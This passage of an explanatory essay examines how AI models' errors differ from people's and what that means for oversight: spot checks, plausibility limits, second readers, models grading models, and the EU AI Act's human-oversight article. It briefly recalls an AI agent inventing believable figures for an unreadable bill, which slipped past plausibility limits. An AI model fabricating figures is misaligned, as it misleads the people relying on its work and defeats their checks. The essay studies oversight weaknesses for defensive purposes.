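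The main weakness of the study by Mancoridis and colleagues is that they didn't give people the same tasks as the models. They show examples of failures that they think no person who understood the concept would make. But plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot it in an argument, so a correct definition may be poor evidence of understanding in people too. The researchers partly addressed this by also requiring correct answers to several questions about applying the concept. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further questions.

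More recent evidence also shows a gap between models' test scores and their performance at work, though it doesn't identify the cause. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Office tasks tend to be longer and vaguer than exam questions, so the models may have fallen short for that reason, rather than because they misunderstood something in a way a person wouldn't.

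If models do misunderstand things differently from people, passing an exam shows only that a model can answer questions like those in the exam. No accountancy exam asks whether the candidate would make up figures for an unreadable bill, as one of the agents described earlier did. Examiners can safely assume that a person who knows accounting standards knows not to do that. A licensing test for models would need to include many tasks that seem too easy to include in a test for people.

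### Spot checks and plausibility limits

Supervisors who can't read every case often read the hard ones, because they assume most of the errors are there. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 cases are hard for people, and that a supervisor checks those 200 and finds every error in them.

| | Errors in the 200 hard cases | Errors in the 800 easy cases | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
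| Person | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Model | 4 | 16 | 16 |

The model makes fewer errors than the person, 20 compared with 24, but four times as many go undetected. Checking the hard cases finds a fifth of the model's errors, the same share that checking 200 cases at random would find on average. But the random check would also show where the model's errors fall, so the supervisor could direct later checks there.

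Plausibility limits depend on how large errors are, rather than where they occur. Pharmacy software can block a dose above a set maximum, and a bank can hold an unusually large payment. These limits rely on dangerous errors producing values outside the normal range. That suits human slips such as a misplaced decimal point, which makes a dose ten times too large. A wrong value inside the range passes without warning, as the agent's invented figures did because it had made them believable. If developers train models to make more plausible mistakes, such limits will catch fewer of them.

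Limits on what an agent can do are more robust. An agent without permission to delete shared files can't delete them, even if a slip, a wrong plan or an attacker's input leads it to try. Schneier and Sanders similarly recommend confining AI systems to decisions that suit their actual abilities, with the possible damage in mind.

### A second reader

Having two people judge the same case independently works only if they tend to make different errors. Suppose that two readers each examine 1,000 X-rays for broken bones and each gets 100 wrong. A third person settles every disagreement correctly, so an error gets through only when both readers are wrong. If *q* is each reader's error rate and κ is their error consistency, the share of cases where this happens is

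*q*² + κ*q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap.

| Error consistency (κ) | Both wrong | Readers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 180 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 144 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 |
| 1 (same errors) | 100 | 0 |

If the two readers' errors are independent, the second reader removes 90% of the first reader's errors. With a κ of 0.5, an equally accurate second reader removes only 45%. But when errors are independent, the third person has to settle twice as many disagreements. If there were more than two possible answers, the readers would also disagree in some of the cases where both are wrong.

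A model whose errors are unlike human ones could therefore be a better second reader than another person. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), using 4,800 noisy photographs, 145 people and five image classifiers. The people rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined the judgments of each pair of readers and estimated the correlation between their underlying confidence in each possible label. This correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a classifier, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers.

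Their theory shows what that difference is worth. A reader's strength is how far the evidence for the right label stands out from the noise, and the accuracy of a pair always rises with its combined strength. For two equally strong readers, their formula reduces to

strength of the pair = strength of one reader × √(2/(1 + ρ))

The gain is about 20% at a ρ of 0.4 and about 8% at a ρ of 0.7. In the experiment, a person paired with a classifier often did better than two people or two classifiers. Adding a somewhat less accurate classifier could help a person more than adding a second person.

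The advantage of pairing a person with a model disappeared when the two differed too much in accuracy. A person paired with AlexNet, the weakest classifier, did not always beat two people. The theory predicts such a limit even if human and model errors are completely uncorrelated. A human second reader may therefore add little on tasks where current models are far more accurate than people, however unusual the models' errors are.

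The result also depends on combining the judgments well. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), which extends the approach to language models, says that confidence has to rise with accuracy and that the person and the model have to make different errors. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, ignoring the readers' confidence and typical confusions reduced accuracy from 93.3% to 89.5% on the least noisy images, and from 74.8% to 63.6% on the noisiest.

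People who combine their own judgment with an AI's in their heads may do worse than a statistical model that combines the two. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when people treat AI advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a doctor and an AI model might read the same mistaken referral letter and reach the same wrong diagnosis. The doctor would then take the model's answer as independent confirmation and become more confident for no good reason.

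The first remedy Schneier and Sanders propose is to make models' errors more humanlike. People could then better anticipate the errors, but a model and a person would more often be wrong together. Steyvers and colleagues instead recommend making AI advice as independent of human judgment as possible.

Whether a reviewer needs to anticipate a model's errors depends on how they check its work. Someone who reads an X-ray before seeing the model's answer doesn't need to, because a disagreement will reveal the errors. A reviewer who starts from the model's answer and looks for faults has to know what kind to expect. The first method takes much more work because the reviewer has to do the whole task, so it probably makes sense mainly for high-stakes decisions and random samples. Most review of AI output is likely to use the second method, where unusual errors are a disadvantage.

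### Models that check other models

Having a second model check a model's work costs much less than having a person do it, but the second model's errors are less independent of the first's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, answering questions with up to ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies.

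Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter measure. Their score is like error consistency, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models give to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

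Both studies may overstate how far this reflects a shared weakness. Random choice is a weak baseline, because test writers include wrong options that tempt everyone, and students also favour some wrong options over others. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the apparent overlap, because two strong models that both answer correctly would count as sharing an error.

Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely make the same mistakes. This finding is more encouraging, but it is compatible with these figures. Tan and colleagues counted every question the first model consistently got wrong, including those the second model got right, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions both models got wrong.

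Shared errors distort the scores when one model marks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model).

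Kim and colleagues explain that a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer, which inflates the scores of weaker models. It will also reject right answers to questions it would have got wrong itself, which lowers the scores of stronger models. The second problem matters most for oversight of new models, which are often stronger than the models that check them. Kim and colleagues advise using questions with known answers to measure each judge's error rate for each model.

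AI judges can be less accurate when marking human work than AI-written work. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 real high-school exam solutions using a scoring guide. The models also marked 224 solutions that language models, told to play students, wrote for the same problems. The table shows how often the judges' marks differed from the expert's by at least two points.

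| Judge | Real students' solutions | Synthetic solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marker, who checked 50 of the students' solutions, never differed from the first by two points. Gemini 3 Pro's most common error on the students' work was giving partial credit where the scoring guide allowed none. Clearer instructions and worked examples of marking did not close the gap, nor did rewriting the students' solutions in a tidier style.

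Mao and colleagues think the judges struggled because human errors are more varied. When they converted the faulty steps into embeddings, the synthetic errors clustered more tightly than the students' errors. The students' next steps were also harder for a language model to predict. Some of the clustering probably comes from the setup, since each model wrote many of the synthetic solutions, and a model playing a student may not make the errors it would make naturally. The embeddings also measure how far errors are from one another, not from a correct solution.

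The result casts doubt on the idea that human errors are more predictable than those of AI models. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and Schneier and Sanders assume that people can easily guess where others will go wrong. Both assumptions can hold for an individual whose answers follow from a single misconception, even if a whole class makes a wide variety of errors. A teacher who has marked one student's homework all year is better placed to predict errors than a judge reading 224 strangers' solutions. People who oversee one model for a long time could gain the same advantage.

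### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

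The article isn't based on the assumption that AI errors resemble human ones, and the duty to understand a system's limitations could cover cases where models fail but people wouldn't. The duty to detect anomalies is better suited to errors far from the intended behaviour than to near misses, because a slightly wrong recommendation doesn't look like an anomaly. Warning people about automation bias may also achieve little if they can't tell which recommendations to doubt.

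For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two people are likely to share some errors, since they will probably compare the same two faces. If Steyvers and colleagues' correlations hold for faces, the two people's errors will be more like each other's than like the system's, so the second person will add less than the first.

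These duties do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the dates, partly because the technical standards were late, but the Commission's July 2026 version of the Act shows no change to Article 14.

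Companies still have no clear way to show that their oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.
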